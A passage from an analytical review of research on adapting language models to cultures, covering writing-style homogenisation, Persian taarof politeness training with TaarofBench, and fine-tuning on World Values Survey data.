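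When the writers had suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell which country a writer came from, and suggestions reduced its accuracy from 90.6 to 83.5 per cent overall and from 82.9 to 60 per cent for the emails alone. The drop for emails is the best evidence that the style changed too, because an email about leave gives writers little reason to mention festivals or food. The 60 per cent accuracy is only slightly better than always answering "Indian", which would have been right 55 per cent of the time because 36 of the 65 writers with suggestions were Indian.

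It is less certain that the writing became more American. Indian texts written with suggestions moved towards unaided American texts by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts written with suggestions moved towards unaided Indian ones by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the significance tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although they come from 118 people. Both groups clearly moved towards GPT-4o's way of writing, which was probably somewhat closer to the Americans'.

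### When a template is enough

Bhatt and colleagues accept templated localization when the aim is to keep the content and make it easier to relate to. For example, a charity that wants to tell the same road-safety story in twelve countries needs to keep the plot and the lesson fixed, and local street names may be all it should change. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the developer first has to know the application and its audience.

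A writer's nationality does not determine the form they want. In *Fabula*, a Google DeepMind project, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) built a writing app with the help of 42 experts, mostly writers, theatre and film professionals, and academics. One of them, a professor of literature and creative writing, pointed out that a writer of South Asian origin might be writing for South Asian readers of English or for American readers, who expect sparer language. Others wanted a model to surprise them or help with structure, and doubted that it could or should supply their voice.

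Writers can object to a national style and still find a generic template inadequate. One asked for a Muslim character and got only a generic Muslim name. Another wanted a sassy older Central Asian woman like those she knew, but the app kept making the character bland. Two tried to get a stage play, but the app kept returning to screenplay format, so even naming the genre didn't always change the form.

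### Why the Fabula team did not fine-tune

Fabula runs on Google's Gemini models, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash at the time of the study. It plans a story as a series of scenes, each made of "beats", short stretches in which something dramatically significant happens. Mirowski and colleagues were concerned that language models already favour some cultural values and pull writing towards Western styles. To avoid reinforcing these biases, they neither fine-tuned the model nor put Western examples in the prompts.

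This is a sensible precaution against fine-tuning on a collection of Hollywood scripts, but it does not change what the model had already learned. In the sessions, characters the writers had not described still tended to come out white and middle class. The app's planning questions and the 63 guidelines for its automatic story rater also drew on manuals by Western authors. The rater gives higher scores to stories with a clear climax and a main character with an overarching goal. One playwright objected that predicting what the audience will feel is the opposite of "open form", which leaves a play open to many interpretations.

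Several experts said that non-Western traditions risked becoming embellishments on a Western structure. One contrasted Aristotle's emphasis on cause and effect with the *Nāṭya Shāstra*, a Sanskrit treatise on drama that approaches plot more through emotion. In response, Mirowski and colleagues plan to develop separate story planners that impose fewer assumptions.

Fine-tuning on texts from such a tradition is another possible response, and the team's reason for avoiding fine-tuning doesn't count against it. Mirowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon in which models fine-tuned on particular writers' works produced short prose that expert judges found true to those writers' styles. This result may not carry over to whole plots from a shared tradition, because a tradition is broader than one author's style and a plot is harder to learn than a short passage.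 The Fabula study doesn't include a fine-tuned version, so it can't show whether it does.

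## Pragmatics and the case of Persian taarof

A politeness ritual is much smaller than a plot, so it should be easier to describe, teach and test. Linguists have compared such rituals across languages for decades. One of them, *taarof*, is the Persian etiquette of offering, refusing and insisting, and it is the subject of an unusually well-documented training experiment.

### Comparing speech acts

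Cross-cultural pragmatics compares how people in different cultures perform the same speech act. It focuses especially on acts that threaten someone's "face", the public self-image people try to keep up. For example, a request imposes on the other person's time, a refusal denies their wish, and an apology admits a fault.

Tenzer and colleagues used a scheme by the linguists House and Kádár to compare such acts by formality, directness and mitigation. Formality shows mainly in how the writer addresses the reader. Directness depends on how plainly the writer states the point and on who appears as the agent, which is the speaker in "Could I borrow your notes?" and the listener in "Could you lend me your notes?" Mitigation is whatever softens the act, such as a hedge, a reason or, in Japanese, a remark that belittles the speaker. An intensifier can also mitigate, as "terribly" does in "I am terribly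 sorry" by strengthening the apology.

They applied the scheme to five emails that American employees had written as if to a supervisor: a request, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and a thank-you. GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese with three different prompts. The first only asked for a translation. The second said that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor and asked for a respectful tone. The third also explained Japanese business etiquette. Fifty native speakers rated all 15 translations for tone. The table shows how often some features occurred and the average rating.

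| Feature | English originals | Translation only | Reader named | Etiquette explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Writer as agent ("I") | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-belittling remarks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Intensifiers | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Rating for tone (1 to 7) | | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |

With the first prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the supervisor's first name and added an honorific such as *-san*. It stopped doing this when the prompt named the reader. (The first names in the last column come from full-name signatures.) The third prompt asked for job titles, so their use mostly shows that GPT-4.5 followed instructions. "I" may have disappeared only because Japanese usually omits pronouns. The emails stated their point about as plainly under every prompt, even though the third one warned against direct refusals.

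The ratings differed by at most 0.31 points, and the difference between the second and third prompts was not statistically significant. Adding one sentence about the reader therefore produced most of the modest improvement, without any training.

What looks like a difference in politeness may also be a difference in what words mean. Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, found that British participants took "quite" to be weaker than Americans did. The difference remained when a narrator used the word and had nobody to be polite to. They modelled a speaker's choice of words with this formula:

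$$U(w\mid s)=\phi_i\,U_i(w\mid s)+\phi_s\,U_s(w)-C(w)$$

Here w is what the speaker says and s is what the speaker wants to convey, such as how difficult a task was. U_i measures how well w conveys s, U_s measures how kind w sounds, and C is the effort of adding a word. The weights φ_i and φ_s set how much the speaker cares about being informative and being kind.

Letting only the meaning of "quite" differ between the two countries clearly improved the model's fit, whereas letting only φ_s, the weight on kindness, differ did not. The evidence for further differences, including in how strongly speakers avoid extra words, depends on how heavily extra parameters are penalised. A developer who attributed the British use of "quite" to politeness might train a model to hedge more when the model only needed a different meaning for that word.

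### Hedged praise and mock politeness

Politeness theory distinguishes positive politeness, which builds rapport through compliments and interest, from negative politeness, which uses hedges and indirectness to avoid imposing. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) had 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) write short feedback on performances such as a talk or a concert. Each scenario gave the writer's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and most also gave a goal, such as being informative or kind.

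People and models both used more positive politeness as the rating rose, but the models kept hedging when they praised good work, whereas people tended to stop. Even so, another group of 156 people preferred the models' feedback in 66 per cent of comparisons. The preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly in their mix of strategies, so hedging probably made little difference to which reply people chose. Preference training on such choices would therefore be unlikely to reduce the hedging. The experiment was in English and did not compare cultures.

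Mock politeness is an insult in polite form. *The Mask of Civility* (Zhang, Xiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a friend who arrives late at a barbecue restaurant, where someone remarks that such a busy man honours the place with his presence. In the study, six models labelled 100 Chinese dialogues as polite, impolite or mock polite. With only basic instructions, accuracy ranged from 72 per cent for Qwen-Max to 86 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao, with GPT-5.1 at 81 per cent. When the prompt included definitions and one example of each category, all six scored between 83 and 88 per cent.

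Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that Chinese models outperform American ones on this task is too strong, because GPT-5.1 was the only American model and beat both Qwen models under the basic instructions. The test set is also small, with each percentage point representing one dialogue. Some labels look doubtful too. The prompts' example of plain impoliteness is described as "sarcasm in drama", which sounds more like mock politeness. This may help explain why adding examples without definitions lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy to 70 per cent.

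### The taxi fare

None of these experiments trained a model. Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, did, after building a test called TaarofBench.

In the paper's opening example, a taxi driver in Iran ends a ride by saying, "Be my guest this time." The offer is a ritual, and the passenger should insist on paying rather than thank the driver and leave. Taarof governs many such exchanges. People decline food and gifts before accepting them, play down compliments, and offer the best seat to whoever is senior. They may also repeat an offer they don't want anyone to accept.

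TaarofBench consists of 450 role-plays. Each has six parts:

$$I=\{E,\,R_u,\,R_m,\,C,\,U,\,A_{\text{exp}}\}$$

| Part | Meaning | Taxi example |
|---|---|---|
| E | Environment | A taxi in Iran |
| R_u | The user's role | Driver |
| R_m | The model's role | Passenger |
| C | Context | The ride has just ended |
| U | What the user says | "Be my guest this time." |
| A_exp | Expected response | Insist on paying |

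The model receives the first five parts and generates a reply. GPT-4 then receives all six parts and the reply, and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the reply meets the expectation. On a sample of 50 replies, its verdicts matched human labels 94 per cent of the time.

Sadr and colleagues drew 30 kinds of taarof from 15 academic and cultural sources. They wrote base scenarios and had GPT-4 produce two variants of each, and five native speakers reviewed the results. They report 100 base scenarios in one place and 150 in another, but only 150 fits the total of 450. At least one scenario is unconvincing, because it has a professor inviting students to dinner for Thanksgiving, an American holiday.

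Taarof is expected in about 70 per cent of the scenarios. The rest test whether a model leaves it out when it isn't expected. For example, when an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers the chief executive some, the executive should accept, because declining could seem disrespectful.

### How people and untrained models did

The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on Persian text. For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios. The heritage speakers in the table are people with a Persian-speaking family background.

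| Group | Correct where taarof was expected | Correct where it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| 11 heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| 11 non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. A model that had never heard of taarof would accept the tea, so the models' high scores in the last column don't show that they understood it. Some of the non-Iranians also misread a host's ritual insistence. When a host urged more chocolate on a guest and said that no was not an answer, one participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

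Even native speakers missed the expected response in nearly a fifth of cases. This could reflect errors in judging or real differences between families and generations. The score can't be used to tell which, because each scenario has only one expected response.

General politeness was a poor guide to whether a reply followed taarof. Polite Guard, an open-source classifier, rated 84.5 per cent of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite in the scenarios that called for taarof, but only 41.7 per cent of the replies met the taarof expectation. In one scenario, a classmate compliments a student's handwriting. The model, playing the student, says thank you and mentions having practised a lot. The reply is friendly but does not play down the compliment. A developer who used this classifier to reward politeness would mostly reward replies that, like this one, are polite but do not follow taarof.

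Training on Persian text did not help either. Dorna scored 40.7 per cent where taarof was expected, one point below Llama 3. Regional fine-tuning of the Indian models also brought no reliable gain in knowledge of local customs.

Writing the prompts in Persian helped every model. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent, while GPT-4o gained 33.1 points, Claude 25.2, Llama 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English prompts hardly affected the three larger models, but Llama lost 11.7 points and Dorna 4.5. The larger models had evidently learned a good deal about taarof but seldom used it in an English conversation set in Iran.

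Prompt language had much less effect on the Indian models, whose survey answers barely changed when the questions were in Hindi. One possible reason is that Persian dialogue contains taarof, so prompting in Persian elicits it directly, whereas people rarely state their views on military rule in everyday text.

### Training on taarof

Sadr and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B. They divided the benchmark into 345 scenarios for training and 105 for testing, and kept all variants of a base scenario on the same side of the split. The training set had 532 examples. Some were replies from the five models, labelled appropriate or inappropriate by the benchmark's own method. GPT-4 wrote the others, which the researchers filtered by hand.

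For SFT they trained an adapter on the appropriate replies, going through the data ten times. For DPO they trained an adapter on triplets, going through the data three times. A triplet for the taxi fare would look like this:

| Part of the triplet | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | We are in a taxi in Iran. You are the passenger and I am the driver. The ride has just ended. I say: "Be my guest this time." |
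| Chosen reply | "No, I couldn't possibly. Please, let me pay for your service." |
| Rejected reply | "That's very kind, thank you so much!" |

Both replies are warm and fluent, so training on the pair targets the difference that matters, whether the passenger pays. SFT trains the model only on the chosen reply.

In a separate test without training, Sadr and colleagues put 12 worked examples in the prompt, one for each topic in the benchmark. The following numbers of correct replies are calculated from the percentages.

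| Method | Taarof expected (78 cases) | Taarof out of place (27 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before training | 29 (37%) | 17 (63%) |
| Twelve examples in the prompt | 45 (58%) | Not reported |
| SFT | 46 (59%) | 21 (78%) |
| DPO | 62 (79%) | 19 (70%) |

Where taarof was expected, SFT handled only one more case correctly than the prompt with examples. A developer who can use the longer prompt would gain almost nothing from this SFT adapter.

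This is probably because the SFT model largely memorised its training examples. It got 93.5 per cent of the taarof-expected training scenarios right but only 59 per cent of the test ones. It might have generalised better with fewer than ten passes over the training data. The two methods also used different software and learning rates, so the experiment compares two training recipes rather than SFT and DPO in general.

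DPO shows the opposite pattern, with 68.4 per cent on the training scenarios and 79 per cent on the test ones. Models rarely do better on unseen cases than on those they trained on, so the test scenarios probably happened to be somewhat easy for this one. Across both sets it got about 71 per cent right, which may be closer to its accuracy on new scenarios and is still a large improvement on 37 per cent.

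There is little sign that the DPO model raised its score simply by learning to refuse everything. Among cases where taarof was out of place, the model got two more right in the test set than before training and one fewer right among the 112 in the training set.

### What the test can and can't establish

If each base scenario has two variants, the 105 test cases come from only 35 base scenarios, and the 78 that call for taarof come from 26. The margin of error around DPO's 79 per cent is about 9 percentage points if all 78 cases are treated as independent, but closer to 16 if a model tends to pass or fail all three versions of a scenario together. The improvement over the untrained model is too large to be chance in either case, but DPO's 20-point lead over SFT is less certain. Sadr and colleagues describe the DPO model as approaching native speakers, who scored 81.8 per cent, but the native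 speakers answered a different selection of scenarios.

Although the test situations were new, most of them probably relied on rules that also appeared in training, because the 150 base scenarios cover 30 kinds of taarof, or about five scenarios per kind. A model that had learned to decline a boss's offer of coffee could apply the same rule to a neighbour's invitation. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the model could handle a kind of taarof that was missing from its training data.

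GPT-4 wrote the variants and part of the training data, and it also judged the results. A model trained partly on GPT-4's text may have an advantage when GPT-4 judges what counts as a gracious refusal. The check against human labels covered only 50 replies. A panel of Iranian readers comparing replies from before and after training would be much stronger evidence, and would cost little for 105 cases.

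The judge also checked only for the expected act, so it could pass a reply that otherwise made no sense. In one scenario, two friends are buying popcorn at a cinema. The judge marked the DPO model's reply correct because it insisted on paying, as expected, even though the reason it gave was "You're a guest in our home."

Other replies met the expectation but gave gender as the reason. Sadr and colleagues wrote 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in one person's gender and called for the same response. GPT-4o met the expectation in 43.6 per cent of cases when the user was a woman and 30.9 per cent when the user was a man. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 46.4 and 32.7 per cent respectively. In one reply, GPT-4o insisted on paying for a meal because it was customary for the man to do so. In another, Claude gave up a bus seat because ladies should have one. Nobody had told the models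 that they were men.

This matters for the training data because the same models supplied some of the replies. If a reply insisted on paying and gave a sexist reason, the judging method could label it appropriate, and Llama would learn the reason along with the act. The gender comparison covers only the untrained models, so it can't show whether this happened.

Some expected responses would also be poor advice from an assistant. In one scenario, the model plays an employee with a seafood allergy whose boss suggests sushi. After SFT, the model agreed but said it would look for a place without seafood. This counted as a failure because the norm is to hold back such needs at first. The verdict may be fair for role-play, but an assistant that advised a real user not to mention an allergy at first could put the user at risk.

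The training results are for English prompts, but Persian speakers will often write in Persian, where the untrained models already did much better. *PILAPS* (2026), a test of English and Chinese pragmatics, found that performance does not carry over evenly between languages or ways of prompting. DPO's gain of 42 points in English could therefore be much smaller in Persian.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have repeated the training on a newer model. *TARAZ* (2026) and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, cite the original figures without rerunning the test. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that a test of one politeness ritual is too narrow to measure cultural alignment. That is true of cultural alignment as a whole, but the narrow subject also makes it possible to state an expected response for every case.

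Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026) come closest to repeating the Dorna result in *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*. They wrote questions about 81 Persian customs and superstitions, including taarof. For each one, a model had to say whether a person had followed tradition in two scenarios, one where the person had and one where the person hadn't. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Dorna2, a version further pretrained on Persian text.

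Llama accepted 63 per cent of the proper behaviours and rejected 73 per cent of the violations. Dorna2 accepted 91 per cent and rejected only 30 per cent. Sakhaeirad and colleagues conclude that Persian pretraining destroyed critical reasoning. A standard measure from signal detection theory suggests a milder reading, because it separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from a general readiness to say yes:

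$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the share of proper behaviours the model accepts, and F is the share of violations it accepts. The function z converts a share into the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. For Llama, d′ is z(0.63) − z(0.27), or 0.94. For Dorna2, it is z(0.91) − z(0.70), or 0.82. With 81 cases of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance. The Persian training mainly made the model more likely to accept behaviours of both kinds and did not make it better at recognising violations, which agrees with Dorna's result on TaarofBench.

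*PragAlign* (Zhong and Hachisuka, 2026) trains two adapters for Qwen3-8B to identify missing information about a situation. The first classifies the facts that matter for a reply as observed, inferred or unknown. The second decides whether to ask the user one question before a separate, unaltered model writes the reply. The training scenarios come in pairs that differ in a single withheld fact, such as who else will read the message, so the model learns to ask only when the answer could change the reply.

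Native speakers ranked replies from this system against two others, one with no added guidance and one with general advice about relationship and tone. Nine Chinese judges gave this system an average rank of 1.61, with 1 the best, against 2.31 for the one without guidance and 2.08 for the one with general advice. Three Japanese judges showed no significant preference. The Chinese result is promising, but part of the advantage may come from the user's answers, which gave this system facts that the other two lacked.

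### More than one turn

The largest gap in TaarofBench is that every scenario ends after one reply. The scenarios cover starting, recognising and returning a ritual, but never a whole exchange. Sakhaeirad and colleagues describe a guest who refuses food twice and accepts the third offer. A model that always declined would get full marks on the first offer, and the benchmark would not detect that it also declined the third.

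Training a model for this would require including the earlier turns in the prompt. After a first offer of tea, the chosen reply might be "Please don't trouble yourself" and the rejected one "Yes, thank you." After the third offer, the two would be swapped. But counting offers wouldn't be enough, because a guest who really is full has to keep refusing, and a taxi passenger has to pay however often the driver declines the money.

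Longer Persian dialogues now exist, but they may not contain much taarof. Jamshidi, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) released about 12,900 of them in *TalkFa*. Roughly half are everyday English conversations that GPT-4o translated with instructions to follow Iranian politeness norms. Native speakers reviewed every translation and changed 2.9 per cent of the turns. Because the translations keep the flow of the original conversations, a character who accepts coffee at once in English probably still does so in Persian. The problem isn't unusual, since *Culture, Language, and Generative Language Models*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that most datasets for instruction tuning are machine translations, nearly always from North American English.

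A smaller part of the collection, 2,070 dialogues from 30 Persian plays written between 1940 and 2020, is more promising. The dialogues average about eight turns, and characters in such plays may well offer, refuse and insist over several turns. But GPT-4o reworded each dialogue to avoid copying the original, and the labels show only whether the dialogue's mood is positive, neutral or negative. A developer who wanted to teach taarof would do better to go back to the scripts and have Persian speakers mark which offers are sincere.

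## Norms and values learned from surveys and scenarios

For the taarof experiment, people had to write and check scenarios for every kind of ritual. Surveys seem to provide training data with less work, because they already record the views of people in dozens of countries. They are hard to use for training, however, because each answer is a number on a scale, while a model has to write or judge text.

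### From fifty questions to a fine-tuned model

Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024), in *CultureLLM*, set the pattern that later work follows or criticises. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose 50 questions from the World Values Survey on seven topics, such as migration, security and religion, and treat a country's average answer as the correct one.
2. Have GPT-4 rephrase each question in five ways, then make two versions of each by swapping in synonyms. A filter drops sentences whose embeddings differ too much from the original's. This gives 500 new questions, which keep the original answers.
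3. Fine-tune a separate copy of GPT-3.5 for each culture, at a cost of about $6.

The nine cultures are defined by language. Answers from Jordan and Iraq are averaged to represent Arabic, and answers from Mexico and Argentina to represent Spanish. For the statement that men make better political leaders than women, the answer counted as correct was "strongly agree" for the Arabic model and "disagree" for the English one.

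GPT-4's rephrasing could change the meaning of a survey item. It turned an item about making one's parents proud as a main goal in life into a goal "to bring vanity to my parents", and the filter did not remove it. Fifty people rated a sample of the rephrasings 4.6 out of 5 for similarity in meaning, so most were probably better than this one.

Li and colleagues tested the models on 59 datasets for detecting offensive language, hate speech, spam and similar content. On average, the fine-tuned models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1 per cent, but there was no clear gain in Korean. A single model trained on all nine cultures gained just over 4 per cent. Adding 1,000 rephrased questions instead of 500 lowered the scores on every task.

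It is hard to say how much of the gain came from culture. Training on the 50 original questions alone helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Adding the rephrased questions improved results on most tasks, although they contain no new information about anyone's values. Perhaps the model learned the answers only with repetition. But Li and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 sometimes declined to judge a sentence without more context, while the fine-tuned models usually gave a clear opinion. On a test with fixed labels, a model that gives a clear answer will tend to score better, regardless of what it has learned about Turkey or Bangladesh.

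### What an average leaves out

A model trained on average survey answers can learn the same thing about a bitterly divided town and a mildly divided one. On a four-point scale, a town where half the people strongly agree and half strongly disagree averages 2.5, and so does a town where half agree and half disagree, but not strongly.

Real answers can be just as divided. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) uses a survey question about how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). The American average is 6.7, but 39 per cent of Americans answered 10, with a second cluster at 1. A model that always answered 7 would be close to the average but misrepresent both groups.

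Fine-tuning can preserve this disagreement. If the training examples included each answer as often as people gave it, SFT would teach the model those proportions, as with the unlabelled refusals to superiors and friends. The variety is lost when developers prepare the labels so that every example has the same answer, because the model then learns to give that answer every time.

This matters more because models' answers already vary too little. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares survey data from people with about 150,000 model responses. A model's answers shifted when researchers repeated a question but still clustered around what the study calls a "highly concentrated, idealized value core". Training such a model on averages would encourage even less variation.

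### Adding scenarios to the survey

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested whether richer material works better. They covered ten language-region settings, the nine from *CultureLLM* plus Greek, and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each one. The training data came from three sources:

- **The World Values Survey**, with the rephrased questions from *CultureLLM*.
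- **Wikipedia**, with one article on the culture of each setting.
- **NormAd**, with its etiquette notes, rules of thumb and short stories. In one British story, Elena texts Tom before visiting and asks on arrival whether she should leave by a certain time. The model learns whether this is acceptable and why.

The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, with some extra tests on the base version of Llama. The test was again the 59 sets of mostly offensive or hateful texts, scored by F1.

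The sources don't always describe the same people. The Portuguese adapter combined survey answers from Brazil with a Wikipedia article on Portugal. The English adapter combined American answers with an article on England, and the Spanish one combined answers from Argentina and Mexico with an article on Spain. The amount of NormAd data ranged from 27 examples for Korean to 239 for Arabic.

### Measuring distinctiveness

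If the adapters had learned different cultures, the Korean adapter should do best on the Korean test and the Turkish adapter on the Turkish test. Adilazuarda and colleagues measure this with a score they call C-DIST:

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

Here n is the number of cultures, and M_{j,i} is the F1 score of the adapter for culture j on the test for culture i. The formula divides each adapter's score on its own culture's test, M_{i,i}, by the best score any adapter achieved on that test, then averages these ratios across the n cultures.

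Take two adapters with these invented scores:

| | Korean test | Turkish test |
|---|---|---|
| Korean adapter | 40 | 30 |
| Turkish adapter | 50 | 60 |

The Korean adapter scores 40 on the Korean test, where the best score is 50, so it gets 40/50 = 0.8. The Turkish adapter has the best score on its own test, 60, so it gets 60/60 = 1. C-DIST is the average of these two ratios, 0.9.

That looks high for a pair in which the Turkish adapter is better at everything. Two identical adapters would have a C-DIST of 1.0, because each would equal the best score on its own test. C-DIST measures how close each adapter comes to the best one on its home test, not whether the adapters differ.

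### What the scenarios changed

The table gives C-DIST and the average F1 score on each adapter's own test. The first row is for the models without fine-tuning, given a prompt that only named the country.

| Training data | C-DIST, Llama | C-DIST, Gemma | C-DIST, Qwen | F1, Llama | F1, Gemma | F1, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 30.0 | 40.4 | 49.1 |
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 29.6 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
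| Wikipedia | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 35.4 | 36.7 | 44.2 |
| NormAd | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 38.4 | 37.1 | 48.3 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 31.2 | 37.3 | 46.0 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 40.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 38.2 | 37.9 | 44.1 |

In Adilazuarda and colleagues' experiments, adding NormAd to survey data raised cultural distinctiveness (C-DIST) by 0.13 for Llama but only 0.02 for Gemma and Qwen, and Gemma's gain is less than twice the standard deviation between training runs. Adding Wikipedia instead slightly lowered the score for Gemma and Qwen. Using all three sources clearly lowered it for both and left Llama's unchanged. Their conclusion that narratives "consistently improve cultural distinctiveness" over survey data alone therefore holds only for the mixture of survey data and NormAd.

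Even Llama's rise from 0.76 to 0.89 is weaker evidence of specialisation than it looks. With survey data alone, the Spanish adapter was the best of the ten adapters on eight of the ten tests, which pulled down the other adapters' scores. Only the Spanish and Chinese adapters came first on their own tests, and with NormAd added, only the Spanish adapter did.

Dividing every score in the published matrices by the best score on the same test allows a fairer comparison. Adapters trained on survey data then average 0.76 on their own cultures' tests and 0.72 on other cultures' tests. With NormAd added, the averages are 0.88 (just under the reported C-DIST of 0.89) and 0.80. The adapters' advantage on their own cultures' tests grew from about 0.04 to 0.08, but roughly two-thirds of the rise in C-DIST came from adapters moving closer to the best score on all cultures' tests.

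The F1 scores are also less encouraging than the comparison with survey training suggests. Llama gained 11 points over the untrained model, but no trained version of Gemma or Qwen beat the same model with a prompt that named the country.

### Fewer unusable answers

Some of the improvement came from models answering in the required form. An untrained model sometimes repeated the text it was supposed to classify or continued writing it, and the researchers counted such answers as invalid. For the base version of Llama, survey training cut invalid answers from 20 to 15 per cent and raised F1 from 23.8 to 27.2. Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute this to better instruction following and doubt that the model understood cultural values any better.

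Survey training cut the instruction-tuned Llama's invalid answers from 21 to 11 per cent, but its F1 score didn't rise. This suggests that its valid answers became less accurate.

The drop in invalid answers can't explain most of Llama's gain from NormAd, though, because adding NormAd to the survey data reduced them by only another two points. The gain more likely came from practice at a similar task. Deciding whether a message is offensive is much more like deciding whether Elena behaved acceptably than like rating the importance of family. Such practice would help whichever country the stories came from, which fits the small advantage of using stories from the home country.

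The researchers also trained one Llama adapter on the survey answers of all ten settings. It scored 34.6, against 28.0 for ten separate adapters in a comparable run. Li and colleagues had found the reverse with GPT-3.5. The combined adapter had ten times as much data as each separate one, so for Llama the amount of training may have mattered more than keeping the cultures separate.

### Swings in general knowledge

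Adilazuarda and colleagues also tested the adapters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects such as mathematics and biology, where culture should hardly matter. The base version of Llama scored 35.1 before survey training. Afterward, scores ranged from 19.7 for the Turkish adapter to 48.7 for the Bengali one.

These adapters had all seen the same survey questions and differed only in the answers. Bangladeshi opinions on family and politics are unlikely to have taught a model biology. Scoring the adapters instead by the probability they gave to each option lowered the Bengali adapter to 22.5, raised the Turkish one to 30.4, and put all ten within 10 points of each other. Much of the original difference in scores therefore seems to come from how the adapters write their answers.

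Invalid answers have an even larger effect here. These are the MMLU scores of the instruction-tuned models:

| Training data | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 42.8 | 45.3 | 68.3 |
| NormAd | 19.6 | 8.1 | 65.6 |
| Survey and NormAd | 50.4 | 55.2 | 67.5 |
| All three | 52.6 | 64.9 | 67.3 |

After training on NormAd alone, Llama gave invalid answers 72 per cent of the time and Gemma 83 per cent. The published code replaces an unreadable answer with option A, so these models' scores are weak evidence of their knowledge. Adding survey data to the training mixture eliminated invalid answers, probably because survey questions are also multiple-choice.

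Llama scored 45.4 before any training, so training on the survey alone lowered its score by nearly three points, although the paper's text describes an improvement. Adilazuarda and colleagues interpret the changes as interference with factual knowledge. Some of this interference may be real, but a developer who sees such a drop after cultural training should first check whether the model still answers in the expected format.

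### Training on the worst-matched groups

In September 2026, Czolgowski and Iyasele took a more targeted approach, dividing survey respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They had three models answer the question about God 100 times as a member of each group. The models were Gemma 3 12B from the United States, Bielik 11B from Poland and Qwen3 4B from China. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which is missing from the latest round of the survey.

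Their metric compares whole distributions of answers:

$$\hat{W}_1(P,Q)=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\right|$$

P is the distribution of people's answers and Q is the model's. F_P(k) is the share of people who answered k or lower, and F_Q(k) is the same share for the model. The normalised Wasserstein distance between P and Q measures how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the people's. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if everyone answers 1 and the model always answers 10.

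If half of a group answers 1 and half answers 10, a model that always gives the same answer has a distance of 0.5, whether that answer is 5, 10 or any other number. A model can do better only by varying its answers.

No model matched its home country best. Qwen did worst on Chinese groups, with an average distance of 0.44, because it kept answering 7 or 8 where 52 per cent of Chinese respondents had answered 1. Gemma answered 7 for nearly everyone.

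For each model, the researchers then picked the five groups it matched worst and trained a LoRA adapter on those groups' answers to other, non-religious questions. Bielik's five groups were all American and Qwen's were all Chinese. Each training set had between 1,000 and 1,200 examples, and training took less than 15 minutes. They did not train Gemma. The table gives the average change in distance, where a negative number is an improvement.

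| Groups | Bielik, trained on American groups | Qwen, trained on Chinese groups |
|---|---|---|
| The five in the training data | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Bielik's answers improved for all five target groups on a question that was not in the training data. But its answers for Chinese groups became much worse, which is a clear case of cultural interference. After training, its five worst-matched groups were all Chinese and mostly elderly. Across the 58 groups outside the training data, the average change was too small to be statistically significant, because gains for Slovaks partly offset losses for Chinese people.

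Czolgowski and Iyasele explain that the adapter learned to push answers in one direction for everybody. That fits Bielik, whose answers became more religious across the board. It fits Qwen less well, because training on the answers of a largely secular population made its answers more religious. They suggest that Qwen's earlier preference training counteracted the change, or that the model was too small, but tested neither idea. Survey questions also use different scales, some from 1 to 4 and others from 1 to 10, so an adapter could have learned which numbers are common without learning what they stand for.

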